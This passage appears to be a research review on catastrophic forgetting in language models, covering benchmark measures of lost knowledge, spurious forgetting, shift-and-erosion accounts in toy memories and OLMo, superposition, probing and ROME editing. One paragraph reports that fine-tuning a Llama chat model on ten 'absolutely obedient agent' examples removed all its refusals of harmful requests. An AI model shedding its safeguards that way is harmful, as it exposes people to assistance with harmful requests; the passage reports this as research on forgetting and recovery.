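The first factor estimates the share of questions the model got right by guessing, and the second is the share it got wrong afterwards. If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 0.067 × 0.3, or 2% of the questions. Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the raw count.

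They tested nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The table gives some of their results as percentages of all questions, corrected for chance.

| Model and further training | Known before | Forgotten | Newly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction tuning | 58.6 | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruction tuning | 72.3 | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning | 54.5 | 10.8 | 11.4 |
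| Qwen2.5 7B, more pretraining on code | 60.4 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
| OpenMath2 8B, training on mathematics | 54.5 | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| INTELLECT-2 32B, reasoning training | 79.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Instruction tuning hardly changed the Llama model's average score, but the model lost about a fifth of what it had known. It forgot the most on questions about sports and film recommendations, losing 25.3 of a possible 79.1 points. OpenMath2 lost more than half of its earlier knowledge by this measure when it was trained on mathematics. INTELLECT-2 probably changed very little in training, so its small and almost equal losses and gains may indicate how much of the measure is noise.

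Many of the lost answers were formatting problems. A Qwen model trained on code would answer a question about a US president and then continue with program code, sometimes with the answer buried in it. When the answer options were numbers, models trained to reason about code sometimes replied with the number instead of the option's letter. When the code-trained Qwen models saw a few worked examples before each question, they appeared to have forgotten much less. Harmon and colleagues therefore warn that their measure may count as forgotten some knowledge that a model still has but no longer produces when asked.

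### Room to learn and speed of learning

*Forgetting in Language Models* tests the effect of limited capacity with two versions of a tiny model of six million weights. In pretraining, one version saw 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight and the other 17,000. The researchers then fine-tuned both on Spanish and tried to preserve their English by minimizing

loss on Spanish + λ × D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of its pretrained version, on text that the pretrained version generated. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained one could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other, and λ controlled the balance between them.

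Language models can store roughly two to four bits per weight. Developers have trained some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, so this limit could matter in practice. Once a model has reached this limit and overwritten some of its knowledge, changing the prompt will not recover what was lost.

Forgetting also depends on the learning rate. Models that learned Spanish at a lower learning rate had forgotten less English by the time they reached the same level of Spanish, but they needed proportionally more steps. Mixing old or self-generated text into the training allowed a high learning rate with little forgetting. Learning less new material did not always reduce forgetting. In a model with 205 million weights, LoRA learned less new mathematics than full fine-tuning but forgot more.

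In the largest experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a Llama chat model of about one billion weights on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that begins a text, the original chat model produced passages much like pretraining data, such as the opening of a clinical trial report or an essay on Cinderella. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on such passages during fine-tuning almost eliminated the forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. Most of the other experiments used models with at most 46 million weights.

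Researchers have to try to recover a forgotten answer to find out whether it was erased or hidden, since preventing forgetting doesn't answer that question.

### Answers that came back

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024) that fine-tuning skews which task a model infers from its prompt, which can look like losing an ability. They found that a different prompt could restore abilities that seemed lost, which suggests that they were still stored in the weights.

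In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "spurious forgetting" for a loss of performance in which the knowledge is still stored and can be recovered. One of their examples is a Llama chat model that initially resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After they fine-tuned it on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it resisted none. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and it resisted about 99%.

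This recovery is striking, but it is weak evidence about whether forgotten facts are erased or hidden. Refusing harmful requests may be a single general habit that the ten refusals could have retaught directly, whereas ten examples could not reteach thousands of unrelated facts.

Zheng and colleagues studied how models forget facts by inventing biographies with six details each, such as a birthday and an employer. They pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 people and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next taught it to answer questions about 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps.

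To test how much of the old knowledge remained, the researchers copied the model at various points, retrained each copy on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. A model without that knowledge would have scored close to zero. The copy from step 150 scored nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of training scored 96%. Half of the old questions is a lot of retraining, but none of those questions were in the test, so this result is better evidence of hidden knowledge than savings is.

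Zheng and colleagues think the model still had the facts but had lost its "task alignment", the ability to apply what it knows to a given kind of question. The first 150 steps changed the weights along much the same directions as the earlier question training had, which suggests that they were undoing that training. Later steps changed the weights in very different directions, especially in the layers closest to the input. Freezing some of these layers raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while replaying a fifth of the old questions raised it to 77%. Elastic weight consolidation reached only 13%.

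### Repairs that use the old weights

In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) repaired fine-tuned models without retraining. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update, then used singular value decomposition to split it into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction of input and produces one direction of output, and its singular value gives its size. They assumed that a few large pieces contain what the new task requires, while the many small ones are mostly noise from training on random batches. For a square matrix, they kept only the pieces larger than about 2.86 times the median size and added them to the original weights.

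They fine-tuned two models on seven tasks each and tested each resulting model on nine unrelated benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three percentage points. The repair recovered 81% of these losses on average, while keeping 73% of the accidental improvements on other benchmarks and 97% of the accuracy on the new tasks.

But the repair relies on the original weights. Removing the whole update would restore everything the original model knew, even if fine-tuning had erased it. Removing part of the update may also restore erased knowledge rather than uncover hidden knowledge. The experiment is better evidence that the harmful changes could be removed while keeping most of the useful ones.

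*HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and adds a small network that corrects the model's final activations. This brought six models back to 93.4% of their original average on general benchmarks. The result is weak evidence that the knowledge survived fine-tuning, because the method learned its corrections from labeled examples of general tasks, which may have supplied some of the missing knowledge.

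### Old facts that returned by themselves

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, found that a model's forgetting reversed as it continued to learn new facts. They trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, on invented biographies with six attributes, such as birthplace and employer. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers in half, then created four sets of people.

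| Set | People | Learned during | Answers drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | Pretraining | First half |
| B | 2,000 | Pretraining | Second half |
| B′ | 500 | Fine-tuning | Second half |
| C | 500 | Fine-tuning | Both halves |

The model learned A and B together until it recalled every fact. The researchers then fine-tuned it on either B′ or C, without replaying anything from A or B.

Fine-tuning on C made recall of both A and B decline slowly and steadily. Fine-tuning on B′ hardly affected recall of B at first, but recall of A collapsed to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later declined slowly. This Transformer had only attention layers. In a version that also had the usual feed-forward blocks, recall of A fell to 53% by step 30, climbed back to 93% and then fell to 75%.

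Nothing about A appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the answers that returned must have stayed in the weights. Even when its accuracy on A was lowest, the attention-only model still ranked the right answer first among the first-half answers for 86% of the facts in A. It got most of them wrong because it now ranked answers from the second half higher.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a simpler memory that looks up each fact with a key:

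key = √α m + √(1 − α) u.

All keys share the direction m, much as all questions about birthplaces share most of their wording. Each fact also has its own random direction u. The number α, set to 0.5 in the main tests, determines how much the keys have in common. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles to each other, so the dot product of any two keys is close to α.

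One layer of weights turns the key into a hidden state. A normalization step, which Transformers also have, rescales this state to a fixed length. A second layer scores each possible answer.

In the two-weight memory, a lesson changed an old answer in proportion to the dot product of the two keys. The hidden states here follow the same rule. A small step of training on the new facts changes the state of an old fact by

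−η × average of [(new key · old key) × δ],

where δ is the gradient of a new fact's loss with respect to its hidden state. Since every dot product is about α, the change is roughly −ηα times the average δ, whichever old fact we look at. All the old states move in the same direction by about the same amount.

When the model is learning B′, this common shift favors the second half of the answers. At first, the model's guesses about the new people are spread over both halves, but the right answers are all in the second, so the errors push in the same direction. If the new answers come from both halves instead, the old states still move together nearly as far, but the shift favors neither half and does little harm.

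This kind of shift can hide an answer without erasing it from the memory. Suppose the memory gives the right answer to an old question a score of 5, another first-half answer 2, and every second-half answer 1. Adding 5 to all the second-half scores makes them 6, so the memory now answers wrongly. The right answer still scores 3 points higher than the other first-half answer, and subtracting 5 from the second-half scores would restore it. The shared output bias in the earlier look-up example hid answers in a similar way. Facts in B escape the collapse because their answers are in the second half, where the shift raises scores.

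### How normalization withdraws the shift

The recovery depends on the fixed length of the normalized state. Suppose the part of a state that distinguishes one fact from another has length 1, and normalization rescales the whole state to length 1. Adding a shared shift of length 1 at right angles to the distinguishing part shrinks that part to 0.71 after normalization. A shift of length 3 shrinks it further, to 0.32.

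Early in fine-tuning, this helps the model learn. The individual parts of the new facts still point confidently to wrong answers, so shrinking them reduces the loss, and the shift grows. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, those parts point to the right answers and the shift hinders the model. Training then reduces the shift for both old and new facts.

Palit and colleagues derived an equation for the rate at which the size of the shift, s, changes:

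rate of change of s = α√d × σ(σG − sI) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

Here d is the number of dimensions and σ is the length of the individual part. G measures how much the shared direction favors the right answers to the new questions over the model's current predictions, and I measures the same for the individual parts. G is positive at first but falls close to zero once the model's predictions have moved to the correct half. The shift grows while I is negative, and the term sI reduces it once I becomes positive. Without normalization, the rate is αG, so no term reduces the shift.

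The reversal comes late because the model learns what the new facts have in common much sooner than what is specific to each. The average error of all the new facts affects every state with weight α, but a fact's own error affects its state with weight 1/N, where N is the number of new facts. In the main simulation, α is 0.5 and N is 128, so the average error has 64 times the weight of a fact's own error.

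Each condition was necessary. The memory forgot only gradually when the keys overlapped little or when the new answers came from both halves. Without normalization, it collapsed and never recovered.

### What erodes for good

The dot product of two keys is not exactly α, because their individual directions overlap slightly. Each new fact therefore also pushes each old state a little in its own direction. These small displacements differ from fact to fact, so subtracting one common shift cannot undo them, and normalization does not tend to reverse them. They accumulate as long as the new facts still produce errors.

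The wrong answers support this. When the memory got a fact in A wrong, it returned the answer to the new fact with the most similar key about twice as often as the answer to a randomly chosen new fact. The same drift affected facts in B, and removing the common shift hardly helped them.

Two further tests on the memory separated the processes. In one, the researchers blocked all changes along the shared key direction throughout fine-tuning. This prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps the memory recalled 45% of A, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. In the other, they replayed 16 of the 128 old facts during fine-tuning and tested the rest. At the lowest point, recall of the rest was 50% with replay and 17% without it, but by the end the difference was only 62% to 54%. Replaying some facts counteracts a shift that affects all of them, but it does little to prevent damage specific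 to each of the others.

This also helps explain why retraining on half of the old questions worked so well for Zheng and colleagues' model. The loss of task alignment may have been partly a common shift of this kind, as Palit and colleagues suggest.

### Subtracting the shift in a Transformer

Palit and colleagues then tested whether a common shift caused the collapse in the Transformer. For each attribute, they averaged the change in the answer scores over all the facts in A. Subtracting this average from every fact's scores removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. In the version with the usual blocks between attention layers, the subtraction raised recall at the lowest point from 53% to 99%. One average per attribute cannot contain the separate answers for 2,000 people, so those answers must still have been in the model.

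With only the average change kept and everything specific to individual facts removed, recall still collapsed and recovered, but it fell less far. The average change leaves the right answers only slightly ahead of wrong ones, and the fact-specific changes put many of them behind.

The timing also fits the explanation. The lowest point ranged from step 34 to step 100 depending on the learning rate and batch size, but the language model had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, the collapse was shallower and reached its lowest point when the language model had learned 89% of the new facts. The memory model also predicts this dependence on the number of new facts.

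Higher learning rates deepened the collapse. Some of the extra forgetting that other researchers have found at high learning rates may therefore be temporary, at least if they measured it before the model had finished learning the new material.

### A language model trained on real text

Palit and colleagues ran a less artificial test on OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about one billion weights. They tracked 422 facts that the model already knew, on subjects such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. They then fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new fact, again without replay. One kind was about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages. The other was about real products whose manufacturers the model did not know. No new answer began with the same token as the answer to a tracked fact.

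They then removed the component with the largest singular value from the update to each of 112 weight matrices. This component accounted for about 15% of a typical update's sum of squares. As a control, they removed a random component of the same size. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts.

| New facts | Step | Old facts, no edit | Old facts, largest piece removed | Old facts, random piece removed | New facts, no edit | New facts, largest piece removed |
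|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

With the invented people, the model's recall of the old facts fell sharply, partly recovered and then gradually declined, as in the smaller models. The initial drop was deeper and lasted longer with 1,000 invented people than with 250. With the real products, recall of the old facts kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact.

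The proposed explanation for this difference is that a product often hints at its maker, as a car model suggests a car company. What the new facts have in common therefore keeps helping the model choose among the new answers, so training never reverses the shift. This shared structure, which helps a model learn related facts quickly, may also keep the old ones hidden. Removing the largest piece restored most of the lost facts here too, so a long decline with no sign of recovery doesn't prove that the facts were erased.

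The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so it might simply have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check, the researchers compared the edited and unedited models at points where they recalled the same share of the new products. When both recalled 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model 73%, so the edit did more than undo some of the training. It still relied on the original weights, as Abro and Tahir's repair did, but it removed only one piece per matrix.

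Abro and Tahir made the opposite repair, keeping the largest pieces and removing the small ones. They were trying to preserve what a model had learned about a new task, and the largest pieces contain much of what the new examples have in common. Removing the largest pieces from OLMo made it lose many of its new facts. The two studies also used different models and measured different losses, so their results may not conflict, and both large and small pieces could do harm.

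Palit and colleagues call their memory model deliberately extreme and expect weaker recovery on real data, although the collapse may be more general. They studied only one pretrained language model. The invented people and the real products also differed in more than whether the subject gives a clue to the answer, so that explanation for the missing recovery is tentative.

### The common shift and overlap between particular facts

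The sudden collapse and the slow erosion both come from overlap between keys, but the collapse depends only on the part that all keys share. In the memory model, it would occur even if the individual directions were exactly at right angles, so that each old fact overlapped equally with every new one. A sudden loss of many answers is therefore poor evidence that particular facts are entangled. Erosion is better evidence, because it depends on how similar an old key is to particular new ones. Savings, the faster relearning that Hetherington and Seidenberg found in 1989, could result from either process, since a shared shift leaves an old fact intact and erosion may only partly damage it.

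In OLMo, the common shift seems to account for most of the loss. By step 80 of training on invented people, recall of the old facts had fallen by 59 percentage points, and removing the largest pieces restored 49. At step 400, the loss was 49 points, and removing the largest pieces restored 32. For the real products, it restored 24 of 32 points at step 400. These shares are rough because the largest pieces may not contain the whole shift and may include other changes.

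The new facts probably made the shift unusually harmful, because their answers never began like the old ones. When the new answers came from the same range as the old, as in set C, the small Transformer's losses were almost all slow erosion. Ordinary post-training mixes many kinds of material, and nobody has yet separated the losses that Harmon and colleagues measured into shift and erosion. Their examples of misplaced letters and stray program code suggest that much of the knowledge that seemed lost is still there, but a model with no spare capacity must lose some of it permanently.

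## Are features that overlap forgotten more easily?

In Palit and colleagues' experiments, old facts eroded because their keys resembled those of particular new facts, on top of a shift common to all of them. Similarly, if superposition causes forgetting, the features in a layer's activations that overlap most with others should be lost first. To test this, researchers have to know which features a network has, so the most direct tests use small networks and invented data.

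### A feature's share of a layer

*Toy Models of Superposition* introduced a measure of how much of a dimension each feature gets, which Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call its capacity. Let φᵢ be the vector of feature i, the pattern of activity it adds to the layer when it is fully present. Then

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature that the layer doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities in a layer cannot add up to more than its number of dimensions.

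*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form an equilateral triangle in one plane, with vectors (0.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0). Each vector has length 1 and a dot product of −0.5 with each of the other two, so each feature's capacity is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. Heads and tails point in opposite directions along the third dimension, so each has a capacity of 1/2.

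A vector's length also affects its capacity, but only if the vector overlaps with others. If rock's vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls from 2/3 to 1/3, and the capacities of paper and scissors rise to 0.76. If a vector is at right angles to all the others, halving its length leaves its capacity at 1.

Scherlis and colleagues point out that capacities don't determine the weights. For example, rotating all five vectors together leaves every capacity unchanged, but a later layer that still reads the old directions will get the wrong values.

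### Three ways to lose a feature

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in the direction or length of feature vectors. A vector can turn toward others, which increases overlap, or shrink, which they call fading. Both can reduce the feature's capacity, and later layers cannot undo that loss. In misalignment, the feature keeps its capacity, but later layers still read its old direction or length. Adjusting those layers can then restore the lost performance.

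They studied these changes in a toy model. Its input states directly how strongly each feature is present, and the layer adds up the feature vectors in those proportions. A reader, which is a vector of weights w, then takes the dot product with the result to give the answer. During training on a new task, an average step changes the vector of feature i by

−η × (Σⱼ (w · φⱼ) sᵢⱼ − bᵢ) × w.

Here sᵢⱼ measures how much features i and j are active together in the new task, and bᵢ measures how well feature i predicts the new answers. If feature i is never active in the new task, both are zero and its vector stays the same. The formula doesn't include the overlap between φᵢ and the other vectors, so an inactive old feature could share its direction with a dozen new ones and keep its vector, although its capacity would fall if the new vectors grew or turned toward it. Weight decay, a common training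 option that shrinks all weights slightly at every step, would still make unused features fade.

Masip and colleagues ran the model with 80 features, 20 dimensions and five tasks, giving each task its own readers. When the tasks used separate features, the model forgot almost nothing, even though 80 vectors in 20 dimensions must overlap. It forgot far more when all the features were active in every task.

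How much the model forgot depended on how the old features related to the new answers. It lost 21% of its original accuracy on old tasks when the features kept the same role, 33% when their role was reversed and 36% when they became irrelevant. When the role stayed the same, the feature vectors grew longer, so the old readouts no longer interpreted them correctly. Retraining the readouts recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

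When the roles were reversed, retrained readers still lost 16%, although the old features' vectors had grown about 44% longer and their capacities had increased. Masip and colleagues think the new task had rearranged the vectors. Suppose an old task counts one feature in favor of an answer and another against it. If the two vectors come to point in similar directions, it is harder for a reader to respond to them in opposite ways. It therefore matters which features overlap, and a single capacity score per feature does not show that.

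These experiments measure how overlap changes while a network forgets. A more direct test, which they do not include, would compare forgetting in features that overlapped a lot beforehand with forgetting in features that overlapped little.

### Weak features and strong ones

Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, come closer to that comparison. They made artificial data with 50 features and used a fixed random network to turn each combination of features into a signal of 2,000 numbers. A second network learned to classify the signals after compressing them to nine numbers in one version and five in another. They could adjust how many features were active at once. Each task used its own set of features, and training included some replay of old examples.

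To find a feature's vector at any moment, they fed the network the signal for that feature alone. They recorded the vector's length, R, as the feature's strength. For its superposition, S, they projected every other vector onto its direction and added up the squares. These two numbers determine the feature's capacity:

C = R² / (R² + S).

For rock, R is 1 and S is 0.5, which again gives 2/3.

Wasilewski and colleagues then fitted an equation that uses a feature's current strength, its superposition and the time since it first appeared in training to predict how fast its strength changes. The fitting method starts with many candidate terms and keeps only those that help explain the data.

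With strength and exposure taken into account, overlapping features lost strength faster mainly when they were weak and new. Strength fell fastest for features that were weak and overlapped heavily, even though weak features have less strength to lose. Among stronger features, overlap mattered less, and in some cases more overlap went with slightly better retention. Overlap also did more harm soon after a feature first appeared than it did later.

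Simply comparing overlap with forgetting could mislead. When fewer features were active at once, their vectors overlapped more but also tended to be stronger. More overlap could therefore go with less forgetting if the extra strength outweighed the effect of the overlap.

The fitted equation is less certain than the general pattern. The candidate terms included every product of the three quantities up to the tenth degree, 286 in all, and the selected terms varied from run to run, though Wasilewski and colleagues report that the direction of the main effects stayed the same. They also measured the length of vectors rather than the accuracy of answers, and longer vectors don't always mean more accurate answers. In Masip and colleagues' model, some old answers got worse because the vectors had grown.

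### When tasks share an output layer

Overlap has a more direct effect if the same reader is used for both old and new features. The reader then works like the two-weight memory, with the feature vectors as its keys. Suppose a lesson raises the reader's response to rock by 1 by adding rock's vector to the reader's weights. This lowers the responses to paper and scissors by 0.5 each and doesn't change the responses to heads and tails. A similar lesson on heads would lower the response to tails by 1. If each task has its own reader, new lessons never change the old readers, so this kind of damage cannot occur.

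Masip and colleagues' test on a trained network fits this explanation. They trained a small vision transformer, an image classifier, on the ten categories of CIFAR-10, two at a time. The first task was to tell dogs from trucks, and the second was to tell cats from cars. They found the features with a crosscoder, another network that describes the activations from all five stages of training with one list of features. Each feature has a separate vector for each stage, so they could track how the five most important features for each task changed.

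When each task had its own output layer, accuracy on old tasks fell while overlap between features stayed fairly stable. The main change was that the old features' vectors shrank. To test whether misalignment explained the forgetting, the researchers built new output layers from the features' current vectors. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but hardly helped on the others, so shrinkage was probably the main cause. When all ten categories shared one output layer, the vectors shrank less and overlap seemed to play a larger part.

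This is a preliminary result from a network with only 128 dimensions per layer. A crosscoder finds approximate features, and another run might divide the activations differently. Many of the features it found responded to backgrounds such as grass or asphalt. In the earlier layers, the important features gained capacity as the network learned new tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that new features take capacity from old ones.

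### What a probe can recover

Most researchers do not know a network's features in advance, so they often use a linear probe. They freeze the network, record its activations for labeled examples, and train a simple classifier on those activations. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) measured forgetting by comparing a probe's accuracy before and after the network learned a new task.

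Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, compare the accuracy lost at a network's own output ("shallow" forgetting) with the accuracy lost by a new probe ("deep" forgetting). In one experiment, a network learned the hundred categories of CIFAR-100 in four tasks, replaying 5% of the old images. The layer just before the output was very crowded, with only ten dimensions. The table gives the accuracy lost on old tasks in percentage points.

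| Output layer | Lost at the output | Lost by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, with new labels for each task | 52.3 | 26.2 |
| Shared, with the same labels for new images | 46.4 | 35.1 |
| Separate for each task | 18.5 | 14.9 |

In their other experiments, a small amount of replay kept the probe accurate, but the network's own output needed far more. A few stored images allow many different boundaries between categories, and the output layer may settle on one that fits those images but gets most others wrong. The probe avoids this problem because it is trained on all the old images.

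Without replay, the activations for old categories soon had almost no component along the directions that separated the current categories. Along those directions, the old categories looked like categories the network had never seen. The rest of their representation was at right angles to those directions. The network therefore first lost the part of the old representation that overlapped with the new task's directions, as the overlap hypothesis predicts, at least for whole categories.

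According to Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, weight decay would gradually shrink even the remaining part once training has settled. With the learning rate and weight decay they used for one network, its average would halve about every 69,000 steps.

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover the old categories from the activations, but it doesn't show that the network remembers them from the old training. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, used a control to separate the two. They trained one network on 19 image tasks in sequence and another on the same sequence with one task left out, then trained probes for the omitted task on both. They repeated this for each of the first nine tasks. Just after the first network had learned the task, its probe was 12 to 23 percentage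 points more accurate than the probe on the other network. By the end of the sequence, the advantage was between 0.1 and 2.3 points.

Nearly everything the probe could still recover was therefore available to a network that had never learned the task. Both networks had learned general visual features from the other tasks, and the probe could use those to learn the old categories afresh. Hess and colleagues suggest dividing the later drop in the probe's score by the amount the score rose when the network learned the task. If a probe scores 70% before a task, 85% just after it and 71% at the end, the drop is only 14 points, but it is 93% of the gain.

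This is much less of a problem for arbitrary facts, such as the invented biographies that Zheng and colleagues' model recovered, because no general skill could supply those answers.

Researchers also need to check whether a probe has learned the task on its own. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends comparing the probe's accuracy with that of a probe trained on random labels. Even when a network contains information, it may not use it to produce its answers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property with accuracy well above chance, even though the property was random noise with respect to the network's task.

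A linear probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the network may still have the information in another form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear ones did.

### From activations to weights

Overlap in activations is a poor measure of whether features share weights, as Masip and colleagues' toy model shows. In the model's basic form, each feature has its own column of weights, so the model could learn new features without disturbing the old ones, even though the features overlapped in the activations.

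The researchers then put extra layers before the feature vectors, so that different features depended on some of the same weights. With these layers, the model forgot even when the tasks used separate features. The old features lost little capacity, but their vectors grew longer and the old readers misread them. When all the features were active in every task, the extra layers made the loss of capacity catastrophic.

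Wasilewski and colleagues' result is limited as evidence about storage because S measures overlap only at the end of the network. Their network had several layers, and all 50 features passed through the same weights, so how much training on one feature disturbs another depends on their overlap in each layer. Two features could have nearly independent vectors at the end and still interfere because their signals were similar in earlier layers.

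The formulas should carry over to larger networks better than the numbers do. Like the vision transformer with one output layer, where overlap mattered more, a language model uses the same output weights for everything it predicts. It also has many more dimensions and features, and some of its features are much more common than others, whereas Wasilewski and colleagues made all their features equally common.

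Some evidence suggests that the gap between output and activations also appears in language models. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained small language models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text produced without some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their own output, but their ability to use those rules to predict how a given text could continue deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning.

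Measuring overlap in a real language model is harder, because nobody has a complete list of its features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that common measures of superposition also count units that respond to a word in all its senses. Such a unit might respond to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money because it detects the word, not because it stores two concepts. Of the features active for words with several meanings, 18% to 36% represented a word form in this way.

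Real features may also overlap because they are related. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish such features, like the days of the week, from features that share dimensions merely to save space, like marine biology and abstract algebra. When related features overlap, it may be correct for training that changes one to change the others.

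## What do the side effects of editing one fact show about the others?

Fine-tuning teaches a model many things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them damaged a given old fact. Model editing allows a more controlled experiment. A researcher directly changes some of the model's weights to alter one stored fact, then checks the others. If an edit moves the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the model should also place the tower in France. This is a ripple effect, a change in a fact that follows from the edited one. If the model also places other Seattle landmarks in Paris, that is spillover, an unwanted change in facts that don't depend on the edited one.

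### A layer as a store of keys and values

Many editing methods build on Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They then ran each prompt again with random noise added to the name, which often spoiled the answer. Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored the original activations at a single point.

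Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the name, brought back 8.7 points. The feed-forward blocks contributed most of this recovery.

A feed-forward block has two weight matrices. The first turns the incoming activations into a new pattern, and the second, W, turns that pattern into the block's output. Meng and colleagues treated the pattern as a key k and the output as its value, Wk. In this view, W works like the two-weight memory, but with thousands of inputs and outputs.

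To edit a fact, they needed a key and a new value. For the key, they took the pattern at the last token of the name and averaged it over about 50 random introductory texts. For the value v, they searched for an output that would make the model answer "Paris" while changing its continuations of "Space Needle is a" as little as possible. They then changed the weights by

change in W = e × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

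Here e is the error, v − Wk, and C is the covariance of keys, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks the directions that many keys use and stretches the ones that few keys use. For any other key k′, the edit has this effect:

change in the value for k′ = e × p, where p = (kᵀC⁻¹k′) / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

As in the two-weight memory, the side effect is the error times the overlap between the two keys, but the overlap is now measured after rescaling.

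This rescaling can make a large difference. The two-weight memory returned 1 for the key (1, 0), and an ordinary lesson on the key (0.6, 0.8) reduced that answer to 0.04. If we calculate C from just these two keys, p is 0. The edit then changes the weights from (1, 0) to (1, −2), which gives the right answer for both keys. But if we add a third key, (0, 1), to the calculation, p becomes 0.6 and the answer for (1, 0) falls to 0.04 again. At most two keys can be independent in two dimensions, so no rescaling can separate all three.

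A ROME edit can change every weight in W, including those that other facts rely on. But Meng and colleagues found that an edit could carry over to paraphrases without spreading to other subjects. Facts in a real language model can therefore share weights and still be stored along largely separate directions.

### How much do the keys overlap?

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, calculated p for every pair among 128 facts in 11 language models, the largest with 13 billion weights. For each layer, the values form a 128 × 128 matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because an edit has its full effect on its own key. In every layer of every model, some of the other entries were nonzero, whereas all of them would be 0 if the keys were fully independent after rescaling.

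Most of the entries were close to 0, but a few were large. Within each family of models, the larger models' entries tended to cluster more tightly around 0, so an edit to a larger model should interfere less with a typical unrelated fact. Hu and colleagues also measured the angles between keys in two Llama 3 models. After rescaling, most were near 90 degrees, which they took as a sign that models tend to store facts independently. But the rescaling could produce much of this pattern by itself, since its purpose is to make typical keys as independent as possible.

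They call the overlap "knowledge superposition". It is closer to superposition of features than to superposed storage, because it concerns the directions of keys.

The most striking example from Hu and colleagues is a pair of Russians, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky. In the first layer of four models, p for these two names was between 0.87 and 1. It was 1.00 in GPT-J, which has six billion weights, so an edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French should also change Bukovsky's. GPT-J also had a p of 1.00 for Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1, which come from rival companies. The researchers suggest that such pairs are closely related pieces of knowledge.

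A simpler explanation is that the names are spelled alike. GPT-J had seven pairs with a p of 1.00, and in all seven the two names end in the same letters or digits. The next highest value was 0.13, for Windows 2000 and the Honda S2000. The keys come from the last token of each name, and at the first layer the model has done little to combine that token with the rest of the name. Names with the same ending may therefore have nearly the same key. An edit in the first layer would still spill over from one name to the other, but that does not show that the model stores its knowledge of the two men together. ROME normally edits GPT-J at layer 6, where the model has done more to distinguish the names.

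### Many edits in succession

Each new edit changes the value retrieved for an old fact by the edit's error times the overlap between their keys, so small side effects can accumulate. Hu and colleagues repeatedly edited GPT-J with ROME and found that the model's confidence in unrelated facts declined until it forgot them. They concluded that overlap between keys is the fundamental reason repeated editing fails.

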